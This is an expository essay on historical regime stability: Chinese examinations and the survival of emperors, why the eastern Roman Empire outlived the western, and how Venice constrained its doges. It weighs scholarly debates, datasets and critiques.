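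Depositions and taxes both fell over these centuries, but that does not show that emperors gained security by giving up revenue. Sng attributes the level of Qing taxes to the difficulty of supervising distant officials, without assuming any deliberate attempt to divide the elite. Wang's stronger evidence is a late Ming tax reform, which took longer to reach prefectures that had produced more high officials. This suggests that well-connected families could obstruct the government. It is harder to establish whether emperors accepted this in return for their own safety.

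### Objections to the marriage networks

The historian Nicolas Tackett (2024), reviewing *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China*, agrees that marriage ties mattered but thinks Wang's map of the Tang elite is wrong. Wang places high officials near the capital and their relatives across the empire, which would have given the officials an interest in strong government everywhere. Tackett checked a sample of the data and found that it placed relatives in their clans' original hometowns, often generations after the clans had left. For example, it places ten in-laws of the official Li Zhengchen in Anping, but Tackett knows of at least 36 members of their clan buried in Luoyang, one of the two capitals, from the mid-seventh century onward.

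On Tackett's account, the great Tang families were a close-knit group based around the capital, with almost no relatives among the provincial elite. They dominated the provinces because local families in different regions could not combine against them. This fits Wang's claim that the Tang elite was united, but it undermines his explanation of why that elite wanted a strong state.

Tackett also disputes when officials' marriages became local. Wang treats Lü Gongzhu, an opponent of Shenzong's reforms, as an official with local ties, but Lü's relatives by blood and marriage were spread over at least 1,100 kilometres. Marriage within a single county or prefecture became common only in the Southern Song, after 1127. If Wang is right that emperors were already safer in the Northern Song, local marriage cannot explain why they first became safer. The end of the old aristocracy still could, because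 it happened earlier.

Tackett's last objection is that the later state was not weak. The Qing built one of the largest land empires in history during the eighteenth century. Every prefecture could expect to have some of its own men in the central government, which gave local families a stake in the dynasty. Those families also paid for much local defence and welfare, so the government could manage on less tax. Tackett therefore sees the emperors as choosing between concentrating power in the capital and sharing it with the regions. This view fits the eighteenth century well but the nineteenth less well, because the court then needed provincial armies to defeat the Taiping.

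### Were later emperors safer?

*Ruler Survival in China, Europe, and the Islamic World*, an online comparison of recent datasets, uses Wang's data to calculate the average reign in each period and the share of rulers the elite deposed. The table leaves out the Qin and Sui, which had seven rulers between them.

| Period | Rulers | Average reign (years) | Deposed by the elite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Han, 202 BCE–9 CE | 14 | 17.1 | 7% |
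| Eastern Han, 25–220 | 12 | 15.9 | 17% |
| Division, 220–581 | 90 | 10.3 | 40% |
| Tang, 618–907 | 23 | 13.8 | 30% |
| Five Dynasties, 907–960 | 23 | 9.8 | 30% |
| Northern Song, 960–1127 | 20 | 23.2 | 0% |
| Southern Song, 1127–1279 | 24 | 17.2 | 21% |
| Yuan, 1271–1368 | 9 | 8.9 | 22% |
| Ming, 1368–1644 | 18 | 18.2 | 0% |
| Qing, 1644–1912 | 9 | 28.7 | 11% |

Emperors were clearly safer after 960 than under the Tang, but hardly safer than under the Han, which had no open examinations. The elite deposed three of the 26 Han rulers in the table, or about 12%, and eight of the 80 rulers from the Northern Song onward, or 10%. Much of the later improvement could therefore have been a return to conditions that had existed earlier, when China was united.

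Some of the figures are doubtful. The Northern Song had only nine emperors, so its row must include rulers of neighbouring states. The table shows no depositions under the Ming, yet an uncle overthrew the second Ming emperor in 1402, and in 1457 a group of generals and officials replaced another emperor with his half-brother. In the smoothed graph from the same comparison, the deposition rate is about 55% around the year 1000, higher than in either the tenth-century or the Northern Song row. Wang's turning point is probably real, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

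The evidence that reigns grew longer is weaker. Yasheng Huang compared the average reign lengths of thirteen dynasties and periods, six up to the Sui and seven afterwards. The mean of the earlier averages was 16 years and that of the later ones was 25, with a p-value of 0.043. Each average counts equally, so 361 years of division with about ninety rulers have the same weight as the Xin dynasty, which had one emperor.

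The result also depends heavily on the Qing, whose average of 36 years is high largely because two emperors each reigned for about sixty. Without the Qing, the later group's average falls to about 23. If Huang used an ordinary two-sided t-test, the published averages imply that the p-value would then rise to about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Huang's figure of 28 years for the Yuan is also hard to reproduce, since Wang's data gives nine Yuan rulers an average of 8.9. However, starting the later group at the Song, when the examinations had become far more important, would probably widen the gap in Huang's favour, because the Tang averaged only 19 years.

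Averaging individual rulers gives a smaller difference. In Wang's data, rulers up to the Sui reigned for about 12 years on average and later rulers for about 17. If the period of division and the Five Dynasties are excluded, the averages are about 15.5 and 18. Most of the apparent rise therefore comes from the many short reigns in the period of division.

Chen and Lin found no long-run rise in reign length among 341 emperors of the main dynasties between 221 BCE and 1911. Their hundred-year averages reached about 27 years under the Song and fell to about five around the Mongol conquest. Killings of rulers did become rarer, but the Chinese and European rates fell together after about 700, and both were close to zero by 1800. The Chinese rate was generally higher and more volatile.

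Killings of rulers also declined in Europe, which is consistent with Huang and Yang's argument that parliaments did there what examinations did in China. But some wider change could have protected rulers in both places, so the decline alone is not enough to show that the examinations worked. The Islamic world adopted neither institution, and average reigns there fell from about 16 to 11 years between 1000 and 1800. That fits the theory, though the region also differed from China and Europe in many other ways.

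### Heirs

An emperor's safety also depended on who would succeed him, and examinations had no part in that. European kings could have only one lawful wife at a time, and sons born outside marriage usually could not inherit, so a royal line could easily run out of heirs. Chinese emperors had many consorts, and any of their sons could succeed. Broadstreet's *The Rise of the Stationary Bandit* reports that more than 80% of Chinese emperors had at least one son. Only 44.62% of the emperors who relied on hereditary rule were succeeded by their first-born sons.

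The Broadstreet article suggests that the younger sons who succeeded were probably more competent. Some may have been, but a favourite consort or a minister who wanted a child on the throne could also get a younger son chosen. Having several possible heirs also encouraged rivalry. The Qing emperor Kangxi twice removed his chosen heir, and his sons built rival factions at court. His successor, Yongzheng, secretly wrote down his choice of heir and kept it in a sealed box behind a palace plaque so that officials would not know which prince to back.

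Chen and Lin found that rulers who had named a successor were less likely to die violently, while those who began their reign under a regency of ministers were more likely to. Naming an heir may not have protected rulers, since those who were already secure may have found it easier to name one. Child emperors were a particular risk because someone else held the real power. *Matriarch for the Patriarch* (2025), a study of child emperors and their regents, points to the conflict of interest between a new ruler and the powerful men he inherits from the last one.

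### The end of the examinations

The Qing court abolished the examinations in 1905, six years before the revolution. Families had spent years preparing sons for a career that no longer existed, and some of those sons may have turned against the dynasty. The economists Ying Bai and Ruixue Jia tested this across 262 prefectures in *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability* (2016). Each prefecture had a quota for how many men could pass the entry-level examination, so places with larger quotas relative to their population lost more when the examinations ended. After 1905, people in these prefectures were more likely to join revolutionary groups, and uprisings there were more common in 1911.

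Bai and Jia also found that students who had gone to Japan contributed to the revolution, so lost careers were not the only cause. Prefectures with large quotas probably also had more schools and better-organised local elites, which would have made a revolt easier to start regardless of the quota. Bai and Jia tried to isolate the quota's effect by using the number of small rivers in a prefecture, which helped to determine its quota.

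Their study explains where support for the revolution was strongest better than it explains why the dynasty fell. The fall also depended on the army mutiny and the court's refusal to share power. The court could not easily have kept the old examinations, because it wanted officials who knew science, engineering and foreign law. But abolishing them removed one of the main reasons educated provincial families had to support the dynasty, and the court had nothing of similar value to offer them.

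## Why did one half of the Roman Empire outlive the other by nearly a thousand years?

The eastern half of the Roman Empire was richer than the western half, its best provinces were harder for invaders to reach, and its capital was very hard to storm. The western government lost most of its tax revenue in the fifth century and could no longer pay an army. The East lost about three-quarters of its territory in the seventh century, but it kept taxing what remained and ran a much cheaper government. Neither half found a reliable way to choose the next emperor.

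### What held the empire together

Rome made citizens of many of the people it conquered. After a war with its Italian allies that began in 91 BCE, it gave citizenship to nearly all free Italians. In 212 CE the emperor Caracalla extended it to almost every free person in the empire. Citizens could use Roman law for their contracts, marriages and wills, and before 212 they also had better protection from harsh punishment than other subjects. Provincial families could reach the highest offices. Trajan, who was born in Spain, became emperor in 98.

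The empire needed few officials because city councils of local landowners collected taxes, kept order and paid for public buildings. In return, Rome protected their property. The army was the largest expense. Augustus gave soldiers fixed terms of service, regular pay and a bonus on discharge, and kept most of them on the frontiers.

### How the Republic lost control of its generals

The Republic had strict limits on office. Its two consuls served for one year, and each could block the other. This worked well when wars were short and close to Rome, and soldiers went back to their farms afterwards.

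Conquest made those limits harder to keep. It paid for itself so well that by 167 BCE Rome could stop taxing its own citizens while still expanding, as Tainter, Allen and colleagues (2003) point out in *Resource Transitions and Energy Gain*. But distant wars lasted for years, so generals needed long commands. The Senate provided no regular pensions, and soldiers relied on their general for plunder and land. In 107 BCE the general Marius enlisted men who owned no property, and from 104 he was consul five years in a row. Historians now doubt that his recruits changed the army as suddenly as older accounts claimed, because the property requirement had been falling for generations.

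The soldiers' loyalty became clear in 88 BCE, when Sulla marched his army on Rome after an assembly gave his command to Marius. Nearly all his senior officers left him, but the ordinary soldiers followed. Julius Caesar also marched on Rome in 49 BCE, after the Senate ordered him to give up his army. His adopted son Octavian won the last of the civil wars in 30 BCE.

Octavian, now called Augustus, paid the soldiers himself so that they would be loyal to him rather than to their commanders. This removed the immediate danger, but everyone had seen how he came to power. According to a Washington Times review (2009) of a book by the historian Adrian Goldsworthy, the war that brought Augustus to power made military strength the route to the throne.

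### The deaths of emperors

Augustus claimed to have restored the Republic, so he could not openly create a hereditary monarchy. An emperor's son or adopted son usually had the best claim, but soldiers could ignore it. In 193 they killed the emperor Pertinax 86 days into his reign because, according to Courthouse News, he had threatened them with stricter rules. The imperial guard then sold the throne to the highest bidder.

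Joseph Saleh, an aerospace engineer, studied the deaths of Roman emperors in 2019 with the methods engineers use to predict when a component will fail. Of the 69 rulers from Augustus to Theodosius, who died in 395, 62% died violently, including by murder, by suicide and in battle (Georgia Tech, 2020). Chen and Lin's figure for Chinese rulers, over a much longer period, was 35.7%.

Saleh fitted a curve to the time each emperor survived before a violent death. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* reprints the formula, which implies the following risks:

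| Year of reign | Chance that an emperor still on the throne dies violently that year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 5 | 6% |
| 10 | 4% |
| 13 | 6% |
| 15 | 14% |
| 18 | 4% |

At these rates, about half of all emperors would die violently within ten years if they did not die of other causes first. The risk was high early in a reign because a new emperor had rivals and little experience, and had not yet shown the army that he could win battles or pay his soldiers.

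The second peak is much less certain. The part of the formula that produces it covers about 12% of the 69 emperors, which is eight or nine men. Nero, Domitian, Severus Alexander, Gallienus and Valens all died after thirteen to fifteen years in power, but in different ways. Nero killed himself during a revolt, members of Domitian's household stabbed him, soldiers or officers killed Severus Alexander and Gallienus, and Valens died fighting the Goths.

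The follow-up study finds that the risk rises at exactly thirteen years, but its formula only lets the risk fall steadily or jump at a break point, so a gradual rise would look like a jump. Its explanations are guesses. One of its researchers suggested to Agência FAPESP that after thirteen years an emperor's rivals may have given up hope of succeeding him peacefully. The published version also cites work linking low rainfall to assassinations, on the theory that hungry soldiers mutinied.

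Emperors who inherited the throne lasted longer than those who seized it or were appointed, and the difference was highly significant. This suggests that a clear rule of inheritance would have helped. However, a father who lived long enough to pass on the throne usually also left his son a loyal army and a full treasury.

The follow-up also added 106 later emperors, most of whom ruled from Constantinople. Of all 175 emperors, 57% did not die violently, which implies that about 33 of the later group (31%) did, half the earlier rate. The researchers credit geography and political cohesion. But rebels in Constantinople often blinded or mutilated an emperor, or sent him to a monastery, instead of killing him. In 695 they cut off Justinian II's nose and exiled him, and he retook the throne ten years later. The lower rate of violent death therefore does not show that emperors in Constantinople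 were much less likely to be overthrown.

### Recovery at a higher cost

Tainter and colleagues count 26 legitimate emperors and perhaps 50 usurpers between 235 and 284, so a legitimate emperor lasted less than two years on average. Germanic peoples attacked on the Rhine and Danube while a newly aggressive Persia attacked in the east. An emperor could lead only one army at a time, but troops elsewhere wanted a ruler close at hand, so a victorious general could expect them to proclaim him emperor. In the 260s the central government held little more than Italy, the Balkans and North Africa.

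Emperors paid for these wars partly by putting less silver in the coins. Nero had begun this in 64 CE by cutting the silver in the denarius, the main silver coin, from 98% to 93%. Two centuries later the figure was 1.9%.

The emperor Aurelian reunited the empire in 274. Diocletian, who took power ten years later, tried to solve the military and succession problems together. He divided the work among four rulers, two senior and two junior, and the juniors were meant to take over when the seniors retired. He retired in 305, but the sons of other rulers claimed a share of power and the system broke down into civil war. Constantine, one of those sons, had defeated all his rivals by 324.

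The financial reforms lasted much longer. Diocletian drew up the empire's first budget and based taxes on a register that listed individual households and fields. Constantine issued a gold coin, the solidus, at 72 to the pound, and his successors kept it close to that standard for about seven centuries. Tainter and colleagues say the two emperors doubled the army, though other historians think the increase was smaller.

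Taxes apparently doubled between 324 and 364, and the burden fell on people who had once gained from the empire. The government made many occupations hereditary and held villages jointly responsible for their taxes. City councillors had to make up any shortfall themselves, so men who had competed for these posts now tried to escape them. Many farmers fled to large landowners who could defy the tax collector.

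Tainter concludes in *Social complexity and sustainability* (2006) that the western government eventually could not afford its own costs, which is his general theory of collapse applied to Rome. Some of the evidence is shaky. The 2006 article says that about 20 senatorial families owned most of Gaul and Italy by 400, while the 2003 article says fewer than a dozen, and both numbers are hard to believe. A larger problem is that the East had the same taxes and the same kind of army, yet many of its provinces prospered for another two centuries. High taxes may have weakened the western government, but something else must explain why only the West fell.

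### East and West after 395

When Theodosius died in 395, his two sons each took half of the empire. The halves shared laws, coinage, an official religion and a form of government, so comparing them is unusually useful. They differed in three important ways.

The West had to defend the Rhine and the upper Danube, with Italy and Gaul close behind them. The East's long border with Persia was mostly peaceful in the fifth century. The East also had to defend the lower Danube, but invaders who crossed the river into the Balkans had to stop at the sea. The Goths, for example, entered the empire through the eastern Balkans in 376 and killed the emperor Valens two years later, but they could not cross into Asia Minor. Under Alaric they later moved west, and they sacked Rome in 410.

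Constantinople was the main barrier between invaders from Europe and the provinces of Asia Minor, Syria and Egypt, which paid most of the taxes. The city had the sea on three sides, and in 413 the government finished a great wall across the fourth. By the fifth century most of the empire's wealth was in the East, according to Palomar College's *Byzantium*. The eastern court could therefore buy peace. In the 440s it agreed to pay Attila, king of the Huns, 2,100 pounds of gold a year.

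The third difference was control of the army. The western government usually placed its forces under one supreme general, who became more powerful than the emperor, especially when the emperor was a child. The East divided command among several generals of similar rank, and civilian ministers kept more influence. Nine emperors ruled in the West in its last 21 years. In the East, no rebel took the throne for good between 395 and 602, though one held Constantinople for about twenty months in 475 and 476.

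### Invasion or civil war?

By 1984, one scholar had counted 210 reasons historians had given for the collapse of the western empire, according to the South China Morning Post's review of Peter Heather's *The Fall of the Roman Empire*. Most of the recent debate is about whether outsiders or Romans did the main damage.

Heather blames outsiders. As the commentator David Frum summarises his argument, the empire had recovered well from the third-century crisis and was not in decline, but centuries of Roman aggression had pushed its neighbours to form larger and stronger groups. Once these groups settled on Roman land, the government lost the taxes from it and could pay fewer soldiers to protect the rest.

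The loss of North Africa may help explain why the western half fell first. The Vandals, a Germanic people, crossed the Rhine with other groups at the end of 406, reached Africa in 429 and took Carthage in 439. Africa had been the West's richest secure source of taxes and had fed the city of Rome. In the mid-440s the western court introduced a sales tax and admitted that it could not properly feed and clothe its soldiers. A large eastern fleet tried to recover Africa in 468 and failed. In 476 the troops in Italy, who wanted land, overthrew the last western emperor there.

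Goldsworthy ranks civil war first among the causes of the empire's fall. In a review, the historian Philip Matyszak explains that a successful general looked like a threat to the emperor, so he had to try for the throne almost in self-defence. After the reign of Commodus, who died in 192, few decades passed without a major attempt. In *Civil war and the end of the Roman Empire*, Omissi (2022) also argues that civil wars, not invasions, were the primary cause.

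Civil war helped the invaders. Soon after they crossed the Rhine in 406, a usurper brought the army of Britain into Gaul, and the western court spent much of its strength fighting him. Two Roman generals fought each other while the Vandals were conquering Africa. But civil war is unsatisfying as an explanation in itself, as a reviewer of Goldsworthy found in Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2010). Civil wars were more frequent in the third century, and the empire recovered. The eastern state also survived the years between 695 and 717, when rebels overthrew the reigning emperor seven times during a war for survival.

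Heather's account better explains why the fifth century was different, since this time the invaders stayed and kept the revenue. Civil war explains why an army that was still large so often failed to drive them out. The two causes worked together, and historians cannot test which mattered more.

In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization*, the archaeologist Ward-Perkins is mainly concerned with the consequences of the western empire's end. He argues that the end was violent and that living standards fell steeply, whereas many scholars had come to describe it as a fairly peaceful blending of peoples.

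### Climate and plague

In *The Fate of Rome* (2017), the historian Kyle Harper argues that climate change and pandemics brought the empire down. He points to outbreaks of disease in the second and third centuries, a less stable climate, and the bubonic plague that reached the Mediterranean in 541, during Justinian's reign.

Haldon, Elton and colleagues (2018) replied to Harper in three articles. They accept that historians should study the environment, but they criticise how he used written sources and climate data. In the second article, they say that he overlooked a major controversy about the second-century plague. They end by objecting that his book leaves out human decisions. Bresson (2020), in *Fates of Romes*, is more favourable and calls the book a turning point, but does not accept its natural determinism.

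Some of the critics had taken part in earlier research that found a broad match between climate and Roman history. In *The Climate and Environment of Byzantine Anatolia*, Haldon, Roberts and colleagues note that the climate was stable while the empire grew and less stable while it broke up, but that the effects differed by region and the causes remain unclear. A cause that affected the whole Mediterranean cannot by itself explain why only one half of the empire survived. The plague of 541 came 65 years after the last emperor in Italy was deposed, so it could have harmed only the Eastern empire.

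It is uncertain how much harm the Justinianic Plague did. *Modeling the Justinianic Plague* reports that some scholars think it killed between a quarter and half of the eastern population. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* outlines the argument that these deaths left the government with fewer taxpayers, less revenue and then too few soldiers. But one estimate of about 5.6 million deaths in the first wave applies Constantinople's death rate to the whole empire, and a crowded port probably suffered more than most villages.

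Mordechai, Eisenberg and colleagues (2019), in *The Justinianic Plague*, looked for signs of mass death in eight kinds of evidence: written sources, laws, coins, papyri, inscriptions, pollen, ancient DNA and burials. None had a clear independent link to the plague outbreaks, and together they suggested continuity. The paper concludes that the plague was not a primary cause of the changes between the sixth and eighth centuries.

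This is a strong argument against the highest estimates but a weaker one against a moderate estimate, because survivors could have taken over the best fields and kept up the taxes, so that the deaths left little trace in pollen or papyri. Justinian's armies also completed the conquest of Italy after the first wave of plague, which would have been difficult if the empire had just lost half its people.

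### How the East survived by shrinking

The eastern empire's worst crisis began in 602, when mutinous soldiers killed the emperor Maurice and Persia invaded. The Persians took Syria, Palestine and Egypt. The emperor Heraclius halved military pay in 616, reduced the metal in the coinage and won the war in 628. In 636 Arab armies, newly converted to Islam, destroyed the main Byzantine army in Syria, and the empire soon lost the same provinces again, this time permanently. Arab forces raided Asia Minor almost every year for two centuries and besieged Constantinople for over a year in 717 and 718.

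Third-century emperors had responded to a similar crisis with a larger army and higher taxes. Their seventh-century successors had too few taxpayers to do the same, and Tainter describes how they simplified the state instead. Around 659 the government cut pay in half again, to a quarter of the old rate. It merged provincial civil administration with military command, and cities across Asia Minor shrank to fortified hilltops. Macmillan's *From an Urban to a Rural Way of Life* adds that much of the economy turned to barter, although Constantinople kept its silk industry.

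Historians disagree about how the state supported its soldiers. Tainter argues that it gave them land in return for hereditary service, and that they fought better because they were defending their own farms. John Haldon, a historian of Byzantium, has long doubted that the state handed out land on this scale in the seventh century, since the laws protecting soldiers' land date from the tenth. In his view, officials moved the armies into the provinces and supplied them there with food and equipment instead of cash, and soldiers acquired land gradually. In both accounts, the government could keep an army with far less coin.

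Haldon's *The Empire That Would Not Die* (2016), as summarized in a Bryn Mawr Classical Review review, gives several other reasons for survival. People increasingly saw the empire and the Orthodox Christian community as the same thing. Local elites gained rank and income by serving the state, so they had reason to keep its taxes and armies going. Farmers in Asia Minor grew fewer olives and walnuts and relied more on grain and livestock, which could feed troops.

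In North Africa, by contrast, senior officials came from Constantinople, while the local elite kept a separate African Roman identity. The governor declared himself emperor in 646 or 647 and died fighting Arab raiders the following year. The Arabs took Carthage before the end of the century.

Mountains also protected what was left of the empire. They separated Asia Minor from Syria, so Arab armies could raid Asia Minor but found it hard to hold. The caliphate had civil wars of its own, and after 750 a new dynasty moved the capital from Damascus to Iraq, farther from the Byzantine border. These circumstances make it hard to tell how much of the empire's survival came from the reforms.

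The recovery was also slow. Surveys and pollen records in *Not the End of the World* show that the population of central and south-western Asia Minor fell greatly between about 650 and 900, and that farmers there grew much less grain and fruit. Most of the empire's expansion came after 840, and it reached the Danube again only under Basil II in the early eleventh century. Simplification kept the government going through two poor centuries, and the empire recovered later, when its enemies had also weakened.

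The western government never had this chance, because it lost its richest provinces while it still depended on paid troops, whose commanders were already choosing its emperors.

### 1204 and 1453

The provincial armies that saved the empire also produced powerful military families. Two of them rebelled against Basil II, and after he died in 1025 without a son, others competed for the throne. In 1071 the Seljuk Turks captured the emperor at Manzikert, in eastern Asia Minor. The ten years of civil war that followed did more harm than the defeat, because rival claimants hired Turkish soldiers and let them into the cities. The empire lost most of Asia Minor, which had supplied much of its food, taxes and recruits.

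A family quarrel over the throne led to the fall of Constantinople in 1204. In 1195 Alexios III overthrew and blinded his brother, Isaac II. Isaac's son later went to the leaders of the Fourth Crusade, who were in debt to Venice for their ships, and offered them 200,000 silver marks to put his father back on the throne. They did so in 1203, but the new government could not raise the money, and a rival killed the son early the next year. In April 1204 the crusaders and Venetians stormed the city from the harbour, looted it and chose an emperor of their own.

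Greek nobles ruled three smaller states, and one of them, based at Nicaea in Asia Minor, recaptured Constantinople in 1261. The restored empire was much poorer. Venetian and Genoese merchants controlled most of the trade, and two long civil wars in the fourteenth century used up what money remained. The winner of the second relied on troops from the Ottomans, a rising Turkish dynasty. In 1354 the Ottomans occupied Gallipoli, their first lasting base in Europe, after an earthquake had wrecked its walls.

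By 1453 the Ottomans held nearly all the land around Constantinople. An official who surveyed the city for the last emperor counted fewer than 5,000 Greeks able to fight, with perhaps 2,000 foreigners to help them. Sultan Mehmed II brought heavy cannon, which broke through the thousand-year-old land wall in about seven weeks. The last Greek states fell by 1461. Mehmed called himself Caesar of Rome, but he already had his own dynasty, army and officials, so he did not need to restore the Roman ones.

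## How did Venice prevent a takeover by one family?

Venice's leading families limited the doge's power until his office was hardly worth seizing, and they shared out the other important posts among themselves for short terms. An elaborate election made it hard for any family to control who became doge, but it probably mattered less than these limits. The nobles also policed one another through the Council of Ten, a secretive committee that had a doge beheaded in 1355. Nobody came close to overthrowing the government from inside between then and the arrival of a French army in 1797.

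### How the doge lost his power

Early Venice was close to a hereditary monarchy. The people elected each doge in principle, but Puga and Trefler (2014), in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, found that every doge between 810 and 1032 was related to another doge. Most belonged to one of three dynasties, and the Candiano family held the office for four generations in a row. A doge could appoint a co-ruler, often his son, who took over when the doge died.

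The last of the three dynasties fell because its doge, Otto Orseolo, gave too much to his relatives. He made one brother head of the Venetian church and another a bishop, and in 1026 he blocked a church post for a member of the Flabanico family. A revolt drove him into exile. Domenico Flabanico, a rich silk merchant, became doge in 1032, and from then on doges could not appoint their successors and had to follow the decisions of two judges. In theory, doges had always been elected and answerable to judges, but after 1032 they mostly kept to these rules.

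Venice placed stricter limits on its doges after a disaster abroad. In March 1171 the Byzantine emperor arrested about 10,000 Venetians living in his empire. Doge Vitale II Michiel, whose family had held the office for 53 of the previous 75 years, sent a fleet that failed to free them, and a mob killed him in May 1172. The leading merchants then established the Great Council, an elected assembly of several hundred men, and used it to restrict his successors.

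The Venetians' main tool was the oath that each new doge swore in public, which barred him from acts such as taking state property or judging cases against himself. The Great Council added restrictions at every election, when candidates were in a poor position to object. The doge also had to consult six councillors whom the Great Council elected, and by 1192 he could do almost nothing without their approval. Later oaths barred him from opening official letters alone or leaving the city without permission.

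From 1501 the nobles also had three inquisitors examine each doge's conduct after his death. The inquisitors could fine his heirs for any misconduct, as they did after Leonardo Loredan died in 1521. Most doges took office as old men with little to fear for themselves, so the threat to their children's inheritance was a useful deterrent.

Such rules work only if somebody has a reason to enforce them. *Constraining Elites* (Smith and Al-Bawwab, 2016) argues that Venice's limits on power were self-enforcing because nobles had their own reasons to watch one another. This is plausible for the limits on the doge, since nobles who let him break the rules gave up some of their own share of power.

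### How trade opened politics and then closed it

Puga and Trefler trace these limits to long-distance trade, which made enough merchants rich that together they could resist a doge. Christian ships regained the eastern Mediterranean in the 960s. In 1082, in return for naval help, the Byzantine emperor gave Venetians duty-free access to 23 of his ports. As trade grew, new names appeared in politics. The doge's documents carried 65 endorsements in 960 and 128 in 982, and on average more than half the names came from families that no earlier Venetian document mentions.

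Poorer men could take part in overseas trade through a contract called the colleganza. An investor in Venice supplied money or goods, and a travelling merchant took them abroad, traded them and brought back other goods to sell. The investor usually received three-quarters of the profit and the merchant one quarter. The investor bore any loss, so a man with no capital could trade and sometimes grow rich.

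This mobility changed who sat on the Great Council. Using surviving lists with 8,178 names, Puga and Trefler found that 162 families had seats in the early 1260s, and that 21 of them held half the seats. By the mid-1290s, 47 of the 162 families had no seats, and 50 new families held 13% of the seats. Some of the most powerful families also lost ground. The Falier family, which had produced two doges, fell from sixth place to seventeenth.

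The older families proposed four motions between 1286 and 1296 to secure their seats in the Great Council, and all four failed. A fifth passed in February 1297. It let anyone who had sat in the council during the previous four years return with only 12 of the 40 votes in the Council of Forty, a smaller body that the older families controlled. Outsiders faced much higher barriers, and later laws raised them further. By 1323 only men whose fathers and grandfathers had sat in the council could join.

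Venice's Great Council more than doubled in size during the Serrata, or closing, from about 415 members to about 950. Of the 257 families with seats in 1323, 107 had held none just before the Serrata. Puga and Trefler think that the established families admitted newly rich rivals because they might otherwise have led a revolt. The enlarged nobility was then strong enough to take the best trade for itself, and being shut out of that trade hurt many more people than being shut out of the council.

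Restrictions on trade followed within a decade. A law of 1324 stopped merchants from shipping goods worth more than their assessed wealth. From 1329 the state owned the fast galleys that carried silk and spices on the main eastern route, and only nobles could bid to operate them. Puga and Trefler checked 381 colleganza contracts against the lists of council families. Commoners, meaning merchants with no relative in the council, took part in 51% of the contracts from 1241 to 1261 and in 27% of those from 1310 to 1323. After the law of 1324, they took part in one of 34 contracts.

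The later contracts are few, and different notaries might have served different customers. But the same drop appears in the contracts of a single notary, where commoners were clients in seven of 44 before the law and one of 34 afterwards. Commoners could still trade in bulk goods on less profitable routes.

The nobles soon became unequal. By the early sixteenth century, 30 men from 17 families held 38% of the shares in the galleys, and they often married into one another's families to raise the money. Many other nobles were poor. Because every member of the Great Council had a vote, the poor nobles were able to push through a law in 1367 giving the council control over appointments to government jobs. Later laws reserved some jobs for poor nobles. This patronage was expensive, but it gave men who might have joined a plot a reason to keep the system going.

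### Plots and the Council of Ten

Venice had violent political conflicts after 1297, although writers have often praised its nobles as selfless men who ruled for the good of everyone, an idea historians call the myth of Venice. In 1300 a popular commoner named Boccono forced his way into the council chamber with eleven companions while armed supporters waited outside. Someone had overheard the plan, and the government executed all twelve that night. In June 1310 a group of nobles led by Baiamonte Tiepolo, whose great-grandfather had been doge, tried to take the city by force. A defector warned the government, and a storm kept the two rebel groups from joining up.

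Historians disagree about why these men rebelled. Puga and Trefler mention one who blames the Serrata, another who blames personal motives, and a third who blames rivalry between clans. The Serrata explains Boccono's attempt better than Tiepolo's, because the Tiepolo family kept its place in the council.

The Council of Ten first met in July 1310 to hunt down the rebels, and it never disbanded. It met in secret and created its own police force in 1319. As few as 20 families controlled it in the fourteenth century, but its members served for only one year and could not serve again immediately, which made it difficult for anyone to use the council to take power.

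In 1355 the Ten stopped a doge from seizing power. Marino Faliero, who had become doge the year before in his seventies, planned with shipowners and dock workers to kill the leading nobles and make himself prince. Several plotters revealed the plan, and the Ten added twenty nobles to their number to try him. Within days of discovering the plot, they had him beheaded on the palace staircase and hanged the other leaders. In the hall of the Great Council, a painted black cloth takes the place of his portrait. In 1457 the Ten also forced Francesco Foscari to resign after 34 years as doge.

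Secrecy contributed to some of the Ten's mistakes. In 1622 they executed a senator, Antonio Foscarini, on a charge of passing secrets to foreign powers, and within a year they admitted that he was innocent. Nineteenth-century writers exaggerated such cases into a legend of constant terror, which is as misleading as the myth of selfless nobles. The government combined surveillance with jobs and privileges, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the long peace after 1355.

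### Electing the doge

Venice used a ten-stage procedure to choose its doge from 1268 until 1797. The table follows *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* (Molinari, 2019).

| Stage | Who acted | Result | Votes each man needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot, from council members aged 30 or over | 30 men | – |
| 2 | Lot, from the 30 | 9 men | – |
| 3 | The 9 voted | 40 men | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | Lot, from the 40 | 12 men | – |
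| 5 | The 12 voted | 25 men | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | Lot, from the 25 | 9 men | – |
| 7 | The 9 voted | 45 men | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | Lot, from the 45 | 11 men | – |
| 9 | The 11 voted | 41 men | 9 of 11 |
| 10 | The 41 voted | The doge | 25 of 41 |

No family could have two members on the same committee, and a candidate's relatives could not vote on him. A doge therefore needed votes from 25 families besides his own. These rules were probably the strongest protection against a takeover by one family.

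The lots made bribery difficult because nobody knew in advance who would be on the final committee. Officials then shut the electors in a wing of the palace with boarded windows, beds and a kitchen. The whole process took four days on average in the fourteenth century and twelve in the first half of the seventeenth.

The first vote, at stage 3, shows how the lots worked against a large faction. Suppose two factions split a council of 480, and the larger has 60% of the members. Nine men are drawn by lot, and they need seven votes to choose the next committee. The larger faction has about a 23% chance of holding at least seven of the nine places, and the smaller has about a 2% chance. In the remaining three-quarters of cases, neither side can choose the committee alone, so they have to bargain.

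Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, calculated the odds of winning through all ten stages, assuming two factions whose members never change sides. By their figures, a faction with 60% of the council would win about two elections in three, and one with 75% would still lose about one in eight. Under simple majority voting, either would win every time. The procedure therefore gave large minorities a reason to keep taking part, but it also gave a minority that reached 40% through bribery about a one in three chance of winning.

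Later rounds made little difference to these odds. A version with seven rounds would have given almost the same results, so Mowbray and Gollmann suggest that the election was long partly for show. Days of visibly careful procedure could persuade the losers to accept the new doge and reassure foreign merchants that the city was stable.

The electors used approval voting, in which each man could support as many candidates as he liked. *Approval voting and strategy analysis* (Lines, 1986) studies how this affected their choices. When electors vote on all the candidates at once, an elector who approves a hopeless favourite does not help anyone he dislikes, so he has no reason to vote dishonestly. But at first the Venetians voted on the candidates one at a time, which made manipulation possible.

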